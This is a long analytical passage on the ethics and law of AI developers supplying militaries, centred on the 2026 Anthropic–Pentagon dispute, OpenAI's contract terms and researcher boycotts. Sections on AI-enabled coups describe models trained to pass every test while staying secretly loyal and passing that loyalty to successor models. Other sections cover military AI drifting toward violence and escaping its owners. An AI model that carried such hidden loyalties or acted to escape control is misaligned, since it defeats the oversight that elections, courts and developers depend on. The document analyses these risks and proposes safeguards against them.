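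Kuipers acknowledges that military agencies fund some virtuous research, but he turns that money down too because he sees refusal as a message to other people. Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper, quotes him as saying that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful." Colleagues would find it harder to understand the position of a scientist who accepted only the harmless grants. Kuipers gives up some good projects under this policy, but he can defend it without claiming that it reduces any army's weapons.

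Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) made a more technical case. It began in 1981 as a group of computer scientists who feared nuclear destruction (Finn and DuPont, 2020, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*). Early members read military planning documents and criticised how the armed forces meant to use computers in battle, including in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects articles from the SDI dispute, including a report for CPSR's newsletter and a 1985 piece in The Atlantic on why software would be a serious problem for SDI.

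Experts who argue that a weapon will not work can persuade people who have no moral objection to it, but their argument, unlike Kuipers's, weakens as the technology improves.

Some university scientists went further and organised a boycott. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* reports that nearly 7,000 researchers pledged neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. They included nearly 60 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The signatories believed that SDI would make nuclear war more likely and give only imaginary protection. The United States never built the shield. The boycott may have contributed, but the original goal also came to look technically unachievable, and it is hard to separate the two causes.

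Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who criticised OpenAI's change of policy in 2024, was active in CPSR in the 1980s. She has since studied, with Widder and Gururaja, the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), they argue that this funding enlists academics in warfighting even when the Pentagon calls the work basic research.

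For AI companies, the question of military involvement now concerns products more than grants. In 2018 more than 5,000 people signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed individually, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had criticised Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon, resigned over it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that colleagues who had signed the pledge could not consistently stay, because they were building the best model they could for a military that wants autonomous weapons, and their company had given up the power to restrict its use. Google may never learn what soldiers do with Gemini, but Turner argues that not knowing does not remove responsibility.

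René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, also resigned. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) quotes his farewell note, titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". He was the only other person Turner knew of who had left over the contract. Dean left in August. In a later edit to the essay, Turner credits Dean with honouring the pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. DeepMind's staff in Britain chose to organise instead, and *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports their bid to form the first union at a frontier AI lab.

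Hassabis has given the most direct reply to the charge of complicity. In an interview that Turner quotes, he said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. On this view, if a democracy loses a war that better AI would have helped it win, those who withheld the AI share some of the blame. Complicity is also harder to assign when a model is general-purpose. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reasoning helps hospitals and schools as well as the Pentagon, and is less connected to a particular strike than someone who designs a missile.

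Turner answers that a company can help democracies defend themselves without supplying every use they ask for. This answers Hassabis well, but it supports setting conditions, and Turner did not think that companies should refuse all classified contracts. Many AI professionals seem to agree. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a 2020 survey by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, asked them about Pentagon-funded projects. Their most common reasons for refusing were discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology and concern about causing harm. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects or basic research. Kuipers turns down both, which makes him stricter than most of those who now protest in his tradition.

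### Secrecy and the direction of research

Even scientists who don't object to weapons may worry about how military interest affects their field. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect autonomous weapons to become central to national defence, perhaps within five to ten years. Machine learning would then count as a critical defence technology, and governments would be tempted to censor publications, restrict researchers' travel and limit work with foreigners, as they once did with nuclear scientists. Public funding would also concentrate on topics with military uses.

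The paper cites the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen as a warning. The United States expelled him early in the Cold War, when rocketry suddenly became a matter of national security, and he went on to found China's rocket programme. The expulsion was meant to protect American knowledge, but it gave a rival one of the best people in the field.

A later paper by an overlapping group, which includes a scholar at the US Army War College, looks more closely at institutions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a university laboratory that can no longer publish freely once it begins to operate under military classification rules, and scientists who find that a defence-funded laboratory has absorbed their programme, with no clear way to opt out. It also warns that rapid militarisation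 rewards developers for deploying models too early, especially in classified settings.

Classifying AI research can make AI systems less safe because outsiders find many of the faults in them. A researcher who discovers that a public model deceives its users can publish the result, and other developers can check their own models for the same fault. If the researcher finds the fault on a classified network, those developers may never hear of it. Military projects might also draw scarce specialists away from safety research, because a customer waiting for a working product has little reason to pay for studies of how it might fail years later.

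Neither paper measures whether military money displaces safety work, so how often this happens is unknown. The history of American AI supports both sides, since DARPA's early grants left researchers largely free but its later ones did not.

A harder problem for this argument is that the restrictions result from AI's military importance, regardless of who pays for the research. The United States has already barred some Chinese researchers from entering the country and blocked exports of advanced chips to China. Such measures affect even scientists who have never taken a military grant. A university that refused all defence money would have the benefit of controlling its own agenda, but its staff could still need permission to publish or travel. Civilian funding does not guarantee openness either, because companies keep much of their most advanced work secret for commercial reasons.

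Neither paper calls for refusing all military funding. The 2024 paper is explicitly "not a call for universities to swear off military funding altogether". It recommends that universities supervise military grants as closely as industry money, with ethics training and administrative review. The later paper adds public disclosure of military funding, separate staff and computing for civilian and military work, and a rule that participation in classified research must be voluntary.

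Keeping militaries out of advanced AI development might also protect civilians in a war. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how this rule applies to a data centre or model that serves both hospitals and an army, or to the researchers who maintain it.

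### The loss of a human check on power

The 2024 paper also argues that autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers who die, which makes starting a war less politically damaging for a leader domestically. It also argues that weapons that replace soldiers at home could threaten representative government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the second danger in detail. Davidson, who works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also explained the argument in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk.

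Anyone who wants to seize a state by force needs soldiers to occupy the key buildings, other units to stand aside, and officials to keep the government running afterwards. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because Soviet forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Leaders know that such orders may fail, so many never give them. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter no longer has to persuade them, and this check disappears even in a country with a long democratic history.

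Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could enable a coup. In the simplest, a head of state replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. This requires no hacking or deceit. An army could buy AI systems that obey the chain of command without requiring them to refuse illegal orders. The person at the top of the chain could then give them an illegal order, and they would follow it.

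A second route to a coup is for someone inside a developer, perhaps its chief executive, to train a system that behaves normally in every test but is secretly loyal to a particular person or group. As AI does more of the work of building AI, that system could pass its loyalty on to its successors, possibly including the models in military robots. The plotters would need only a small part of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

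A small group could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems. If one project got far enough ahead, its leaders might have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in cyberattack, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They could use this advantage to gain power gradually, and might face little resistance by the time they acted openly.

The proposed safeguards are meant to make seizing power depend on many people's consent again. Developers would train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and would write the same rule into their contracts with governments. Independent teams would inspect the models, their training data and their code for hidden loyalties. Developers would also give several outside bodies access to their most capable systems. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person could direct enough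 of it to seize power. The report advises against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

These safeguards are relevant to the dispute over "any lawful use" clauses. Such a clause would not oblige a developer to assist a coup, because a coup is illegal. But a president who overstays a term or dissolves a legislature will usually claim legal authority for it, and a model's response will depend on whose interpretation of the law it follows. A model that always follows its commander's interpretation provides no check, but one that applies its own may refuse a lawful order in wartime, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Claude.

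Readers of a forum version of the report disagreed about how a human coup relates to an AI takeover. One commenter argued that a coup carried out with AI would make an AI takeover easier. The plotter would have to trust the AI with power and could not easily use other people to supervise it, which would give a system with its own aims a chance to take control.

The argument does not fully justify refusal, because company leaders could instil secret loyalties or hoard the best systems without any military contract, and a government that knew little about AI would struggle to notice. The safeguard of buying from several suppliers also requires the military to buy AI. The argument is therefore strongest against a state-led project and the large-scale replacement of soldiers, and much weaker against selling a model that summarises intelligence reports. Supporters of refusal can answer that dependence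 grows gradually, and that an army that cannot function without AI will resist new limits, so the technology should be withheld before then. No AI-enabled coup has taken place, so the argument relies on a forecast about future systems, but a long historical record supports the claim that reluctant soldiers restrain rulers.

### Systems built to defeat people

Even with those safeguards in place, some writers would object to the purpose of military AI. Most safety research aims to build systems that do not harm people, but a military system has to harm some people. Turchin and Denkenberger illustrate the danger in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018). In their example, the world is divided into two hostile sides, A and non-A, and each has an AI whose goal is to kill everyone on the other side. Each AI spares its own side, but together they have the same goal as a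 single AI built to kill all humans.

The chapter also describes how such a system's values might drift. An AI tends to solve problems with tools it has already tested. One that is better at violence than at negotiation will probably choose violence more often, and it may keep preparing for war after the original enemy is gone. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to a defence industry that lobbies its government for more military action.

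They also list functions that advanced military AI would probably take on, and argue that each could cause a global catastrophe even if the AI never improved itself. A planning system could advise its commanders that they must strike first or lose forever. An early-warning system could raise a false alarm that people would find harder to recognise as a mistake. Two opposing systems could become unstable within minutes or milliseconds, as automated trading did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

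The two-sided case is weaker than it seems, because few states want to kill everyone on the other side. Most wars have limited aims, such as territory or a change of policy, and an AI that pursued one of those would have no reason to exterminate anybody. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that the real world is more complex than their example, and the chapter reports no experiments. The argument from drift is stronger, because it requires no genocidal goal, only long training and use in which the system succeeds by overpowering opponents. Today's military models began as general ones with mostly civilian customers, which probably weakens the effect, though that would not hold for a model that a military adapted heavily for combat.

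Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a benevolent AI with large ambitions would have to arm itself against rivals. They also expect military projects to have an early advantage, because an AI that shares its owners' wish for dominance can count on their help, whereas one that rebels must escape its owners while trying to improve itself. If that is right, civilian developers who stay out of military projects leave the early advantage to those they most distrust. The chapter's remedies are therefore collective and include a worldwide ban on creating such AI, an internationally controlled system that stops dangerous rivals from appearing, and a large number of AI systems that balance one another.

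### Whether refusal only passes the work to others

All four arguments face the difficulty that another company can replace one that refuses. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and other companies followed. If the replacement is less careful, refusal could leave soldiers with a worse model under weaker terms, and the people most worried about safety would lose their influence over it.

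This objection does not defeat Kuipers's position, which never depended on the outcome. Most people accept that a wrong act is still wrong even if another buyer or seller is willing to do it. This reasoning works well for an individual scientist with a clear conviction. It is harder to rely on for a company that justifies its existence by the results it expects to achieve, since that company has to consider what happens after it says no.

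Turner cares about the outcome, and concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon regardless of what Google did. But Turner hoped that if Google had shown independence early, it might have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in holding out for limits. Turner also thought that a handful of people could force a decision, because AI teams depend on a few researchers whom a company cannot easily replace. The plan was for Dean to tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would leave if the company signed. Turner saw no sign that Dean made this threat, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

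Some evidence suggests that refusals have effects years later. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018. Google employees' support for Anthropic in court added to their concern. An academic boycott had a more definite result in 2018, when AI researchers from 30 countries protested against a new military AI centre at KAIST, a South Korean university. KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons, and the organisers ended the boycott. But KAIST was a single university with a reputation to protect, and no government was threatening to punish it. Despite those officials' reluctance, the Pentagon eventually signed with Google, and past refusals have led the military to keep substitutes ready. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said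 the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI provider.

The usual alternative to leaving is to stay and argue from within. Hassabis has said that working with Google's leadership allowed him to take part in discussions about safety. Turner replies that Hassabis was able to do so throughout the negotiations, and that the contract still contained no binding limit. Turner grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse that outsiders could not see. Arguing from within appears to have worked at least once. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

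According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, armed forces around the world say they lack the AI expertise to update their rules, and early regulation came mainly from defence officials with little scientific help. If researchers who understand how models fail will not talk to the military, others will write the tests. Researchers who refuse to build military systems can partly answer this objection by still giving advice. A scientist can testify about a weapon's faults, as CPSR's members did, without taking money to build it. But an outside critic of a classified system may not have seen it in operation.

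Refusing to develop AI for militaries is hardest to defend when a hostile state would develop it instead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an aggressive power that rejects all limits and, over years or decades, develops autonomous weapons that neither conventional forces nor nuclear deterrence can counter. They concede that other states might then have to build such weapons themselves. They consider this outcome far from certain and note that no military yet depended on autonomous weapons when they wrote in 2024. But a defence ministry has to plan for it years in advance, without knowing whether it will happen.

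## The case for military use without limits set by the developer

A defence ministry that takes a rival seriously will want the best models available and will not want their developers to decide how it may use them. The Pentagon's leaders and their supporters hold that a military should be free to use a model for anything the law allows. They argue that elected officials, not companies, are accountable for wars, that a supplier who can refuse is dangerous in a crisis, and that enemy armies face no such refusals. They add that the law already forbids the worst uses.

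### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the official position in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and chose seven projects to lead this change. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Hegseth wants Open Arsenal to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil, the platform over which the dispute with Anthropic began, offers frontier models to three million civilian and military staff. The other three projects cover simulation, deterrence and office work.

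Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The obstacles he wants removed include rules on testing and certification.

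Hegseth also barred the department from using models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and required it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to make "any lawful use" wording standard in AI contracts, though Anthropic's deadline came more than four months earlier. The wording matters only where the law allows a use that the developer would prohibit.

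### Who answers for a war

In the United States, Congress declares war and pays for the armed forces, the president commands them, and voters can remove both. Soldiers carry out lawful orders from those officials. A company's chief executive is not part of that chain of command. Voters cannot remove the person who wrote a developer's limit, even if it leads to deaths or stops an operation that the public supports.

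On February 27, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had already said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of such decisions (Fortune, 2026). The few defenders of this position outside government make the same argument more calmly. Thayer wrote that the people most accountable to Americans, not "profit-seeking corporations", should define the terms of war.

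The developers' record of changing their rules supports this argument. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, and Google dropped its promises about weapons, simply by rewriting their policies. Those changes loosened the limits, but new management could tighten them just as easily. A military that relied on several developers might have to follow several sets of rules, any of which could change without public debate.

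Thayer's colleague O'Neill (2026) argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company also takes on a duty by entering the business. In O'Neill's view, because Anthropic sold its technology to the military and presented it as vital to the country's future, it cannot decide when the country may use that technology to defend itself. O'Neill's reason is that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

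"Veto" overstates a developer's power, however. A developer can keep its own model out of an operation, but the military can still go ahead with another model or with none. Democratic control also includes Congress, which has not voted to make AI suppliers accept every lawful use. The "any lawful use" rule came from a secretary's memorandum.

### Dependence on a supplier that can refuse

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden administration officials who signed the first of them had not been paying attention. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access to its model.

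The risk grows with use, because contractors build software around a model, and staff who learn to work with it get out of practice at the older way of doing the job. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is roughly how long a replacement takes, but a commander whose supplier objects during an operation may have only hours.

In September 2022 Elon Musk refused an emergency request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. An executive whom no Ukrainian had elected had therefore decided whether a country under invasion could use the service in a lawful operation.

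The example fits Claude imperfectly, because Musk's company was running the satellites, while Anthropic cannot switch off a model the Pentagon has installed. But the Pentagon still relies on Anthropic for updates, as the D.C. Circuit noted in April when it declined to suspend the company's exclusion. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, the judges objected to making the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a conflict. Judge Henderson, who later dissented from the final ruling, was on that panel.

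Even a short list of limits needs interpretation. Someone has to decide how many people a search must cover before it becomes mass surveillance, or whether a system that shoots down incoming missiles on its own counts as an autonomous weapon. If the contract leaves these questions open, a commander may need an answer from the company's lawyers as well as the army's.

Officials also worry about limits they cannot see. Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* quotes Michael as saying on television that preferences "baked into the model" could leave troops with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor". He presumably meant that a contractor might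 use Claude to design equipment, and that a model whose training discouraged weapons work might do the job badly without anyone noticing.

That is possible in principle, but the government produced little evidence for it. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* pointed out that the military was still using Claude when Michael spoke, though an army that depends on a tool it distrusts may have to keep using it until a replacement arrives. The warning of "drift" in Michael's written reasons is more clearly weak. He said Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that an installed model is static and cannot degrade on its own.

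Hegseth's strategy contains another remedy for dependence on a single developer. It tells programme managers to build systems from parts they can replace quickly, an approach Defense One (2026) described as generally good for startups. If a commander can swap one model for another, one developer's refusal does less damage, and the case for forbidding all limits is weaker. The remedy would fail if every leading developer adopted the same limits, which Pentagon officials may reasonably want to prevent.

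### What the law already forbids

The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its supporters add that the law already protects people from the abuses developers fear. The Constitution bars unreasonable searches, statutes restrict intelligence collection on Americans, and the law of war requires forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They argue that a developer's limits are therefore unnecessary, and that such limits give a private company a say in whether the government has broken them.

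Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so Anthropic's limit would rule out something that current policy permits. If the law forbade everything on Anthropic's list, the clause and the list would allow the same uses, and the parties would be arguing only about who interprets the rules.

A supporter of the Pentagon can argue that its policy is right to permit weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. A fast missile may leave no time for that approval, and a complete ban could lead to the deaths of a ship's crew. The officials who wrote the policy weighed such cases. They can change it when the technology improves, whereas a limit in a supplier's contract might stay in place after the reason for it has gone.

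In its February statement, Anthropic replied that autonomous weapons need safeguards that "don't exist today". It also said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of Claude. Anthropic is not well placed to judge this, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model. Even if the claim is accurate, it covers only adoption so far, and a defence ministry also has to plan for future wars.

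### Rivals who face no refusals

Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last "for the foreseeable future". A government that can order its companies to cooperate does not have to negotiate over their principles. If only one side's developers impose limits, its forces will have fewer options, and the enemy may learn which options are missing. Michael believes the Pentagon already needs to catch up. According to Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, he has stressed that it historically used too little AI.

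Some military writers think the approach of general AI makes this far more urgent. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) calls general AI the ultimate asymmetric weapon and argues that the "Free World" must win the race to build it. In his view, a country without it would have no defence against one that used it for evil. Some who accept this premise conclude that the state should build general AI itself.

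Zweibelson's article also warns against trusting such a system. In its opening scenario, an American general AI persuades the country's leaders to give it control of all their defences, arguing that nothing else can stop China's. Within hours the two systems have destroyed each other and most modern technology. An officer who believed this forecast would want a strong military programme but would also have good reason to restrict what the system could control.

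Competition with rival militaries justifies some uses of AI much better than others. Autonomous weapons might determine who wins a battle against an army that has them. Mass surveillance of Americans would give no comparable advantage over a foreign army, though officials might defend it as a way to catch spies. The strategy's public text does not name a rival or describe what any rival's forces may do with AI, so it gives no evidence for the imbalance it assumes.

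### Aircraft, missiles and models

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that the maker of an AI model should have no more say over its military use than the maker of a missile has over where the army fires it. The comparison holds in several respects. In both cases, commanders choose the targets and answer for the choice. Both products must also work when a soldier needs them, and a missile would be useless if its maker's restrictions kept it from launching.

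Aircraft makers do publish limits, such as the highest safe speed and the heaviest safe load, and pilots normally obey them. Anthropic describes its usage policy in similar terms, as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". But a pilot in danger can exceed the maker's limits and accept the risk, whereas a use restriction forbids the use even if the military is willing to accept the risk. In this respect the comparison favours the Pentagon, and it does so even more on surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly about how a government should treat its citizens.

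Buyers of weapons sometimes accept a supplier's limits. The United States attaches conditions to arms it sells abroad, and for a time it forbade Ukraine to fire some American missiles deep into Russia. This shows that an army can fight under conditions set by someone else, though Ukraine often complained about them. But the supplier in such cases is a government that answers to its own voters, so the example does not settle what limits a company may set.

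Zweibelson writes that engineers craft a car but grow an AI model. A car's maker can find the part that made the brakes fail, but if the AI driving the car makes a fatal decision, nobody can identify which of its billions of parameters were responsible. A buyer therefore cannot inspect a model as it would a missile or an aircraft, and must judge it mainly by testing how it behaves.

A developer also shapes how its model responds to instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document of principles it calls a constitution. In testimony cited by the D.C. Circuit, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said this makes the model balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respect values such as privacy and political freedom. According to Fortune (2026), Michael saw a company trying to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". But a developer cannot deliver a model without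 some kind of character, and even a model trained to obey every order would reflect its developer's choice.

The Pentagon can argue from this difference that it needs to trust an AI developer more than a missile maker, because the developer's values are built into the product. A developer can answer that its warnings deserve more weight, because it knows more about how its model fails than any inspection would reveal. An "any lawful use" clause does little to address either concern. It lets a soldier ask for anything lawful, but the model may still refuse or make a mistake, because the clause doesn't change how the model was trained.

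Hegseth wants each new AI model within 30 days of its release, whereas an air force may test an aircraft for years and then fly the same type for decades. Every new version of a model may behave differently. Judge Lin answered the fear of hidden faults by noting that the Pentagon tests each version before use, but a 30-day schedule leaves less time for those tests. The military would therefore have to rely more on what the developer says about its own product, which is the dependence that Hegseth and Michael object to.

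A missile's design also limits what it can be used for. A government that wants to read citizens' messages must buy something else, perhaps with separate approval from Congress. But it can use a general-purpose AI model for both payroll and surveillance under the same contract. The decision to buy the model therefore doesn't settle how it will be used, and a developer's use restrictions partly replace the limit that the design of older weapons provided.

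### When the law is out of date or secret

Critics of the clause say that AI has invalidated assumptions behind surveillance law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in ways the law "was not written to address". A government can buy location records, read public posts and search its own files, and each step may be lawful. Ordinary people once had some protection because analysts lacked the time to combine all this information for everyone, but a model can combine it for millions. Anthropic also feared that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

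Defenders of the clause reply that Congress should fix an outdated law. They say a company can lobby for a new statute like anyone else, but should not set the rule itself through a contract. This is reasonable, but a new law may come years after the surveillance has begun. The democratic argument is also at its weakest here, because it relies on voters to control the military, and mass surveillance can be used against those voters or against the journalists and opposition politicians who keep them informed.

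The word "lawful" is also a problem because government lawyers usually interpret the law first, often in secret. Parnell did not explain what the Pentagon meant by "all lawful purposes". For years the Pentagon's National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, relying on an interpretation of the Patriot Act that a secret court had accepted. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not authorise it. Until then, a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had no contractual ground to object.

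The government can answer that inspectors general, congressional committees and judges already oversee secret programmes and have a better claim to do so than a company. A developer that cannot see a classified network would also struggle to notice misuse. But the phone programme went before a court and congressional committees and still continued for years. A contract limit would at least have added another restriction for the agency's lawyers to get around.

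### The freedom not to sell

Sellers routinely turn down customers and set terms, and most people see nothing undemocratic in it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), a free-market group, told Lin's court that the government's actions against Anthropic threatened the free market. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar said that if a model does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it.

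The same freedom allows the Pentagon to insist on its clause. A buyer may choose to buy only unrestricted products, even for poor reasons, and walk away from any seller who disagrees. The arguments from accountability and operational risk give the Pentagon good reasons to do so, but they do not establish that a developer has a duty to supply it, and without that duty the developer may refuse.

O'Neill comes close to claiming that companies already deeply involved in defence have such a duty. The law imposes similar duties on some businesses. Railways and telephone companies, for example, have long had to serve the public on equal terms, because customers had nowhere else to go. Legislatures created most of those duties openly and in advance, and usually gave the companies a regulator to appeal to. Congress could do the same for frontier models if it thought the country depended on them.

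## The case for military involvement on stated conditions

In its negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic took a position between refusing military work and accepting any lawful use. Supporters of this position think democracies should have advanced AI for their defence, but they want to prohibit some uses and to keep soldiers from coming to depend on systems that nobody has tested for the job. Dario Amodei, who was also defending his company's terms, made the best-known argument for this view in an essay in January 2026 and in the statement that rejected Hegseth's ultimatum on February 26.

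### Amodei's two limits and their different grounds

In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". If a democracy deserves the best weapons because its citizens are free, the same reason limits how it can use them, since it cannot sensibly use them to end that freedom.

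According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei named four technologies that autocracies could turn on their own people: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to an individual over years, and strategic advice from AI. He set absolute limits only on domestic surveillance and propaganda, and treated the other two as more complicated.

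In February, Amodei (2026) addressed the two disputed uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, but objected that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

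A limit that keeps models out of weapons because they are unreliable can end once they are reliable enough. But Amodei did not say what test would show this or who would judge the result, so the Pentagon could fairly worry that a temporary limit would last as long as Anthropic wanted.

The ban on mass domestic surveillance is a matter of principle, and a more reliable model would only make such surveillance more effective. Amodei gave the example of the detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the government can buy without a warrant. He noted that the intelligence agencies acknowledge the privacy problem and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. A new statute with the same purpose could make Anthropic's clause unnecessary.

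The two grounds overlap more than the statement suggests. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons in the essay was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". The same fear underlies the argument about AI-enabled coups, and better engineering would not remove it. Anthropic's lawyers later blurred the distinction too. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic described Claude as unsafe for both uses, but on surveillance it argued that the law does not account for what AI can do with so much information. That objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

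Fixing the limits in advance also helps commanders plan. A commander who knows before a war that a model is unavailable for some task can train people or buy another system to do it. If the developer decides case by case, the commander learns of the objection during the operation, as Pentagon officials said they feared. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

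### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the announcement that Anthropic would be excluded. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are also Anthropic's limits. Yet OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes".

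The contract reconciles these commitments by defining most of its limits through existing law and policy. The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That sentence alone would allow autonomous weapons wherever Pentagon policy does, and current policy does not ban them. But the contract covers only models that run in the cloud, and OpenAI says these could not power a fully autonomous weapon because it would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI's limit on weapons therefore depends more on how it delivers the model than on what the Pentagon has promised.

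OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said it would have more control over the model because it would run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances, whereas other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. The comparison is partly fair, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy, but Anthropic's prohibitions were clearer.

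Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon conceded that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Users had begun a boycott, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On March 2 OpenAI published an addition to the deal, under which, "consistent with applicable laws", the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A second sentence extended the ban to deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", the kind of data Amodei had used as his example.

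### The formulas applied to bought location data

Suppose an office responsible for protecting military bases buys a year of phone location records for everyone in an American city. The office is not part of an intelligence agency. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The office's analysts could ask a model to identify where each phone's owner lives, works and worships, or to follow one local activist for months. They could also ask it to find every phone that had been at both a naval base and a foreign embassy, in the hope of catching spies.

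| Request | "Any lawful use" alone | OpenAI's wording of February 28 | OpenAI's wording of March 2 | Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile everyone in the city | Allowed if government lawyers consider it lawful | Unclear: it bars only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information | Forbidden on a plain reading | Forbidden |
| Follow one activist | Allowed if government lawyers consider it lawful | Unclear, for the same reason | Forbidden on a plain reading | Probably allowed, because it is not mass surveillance |
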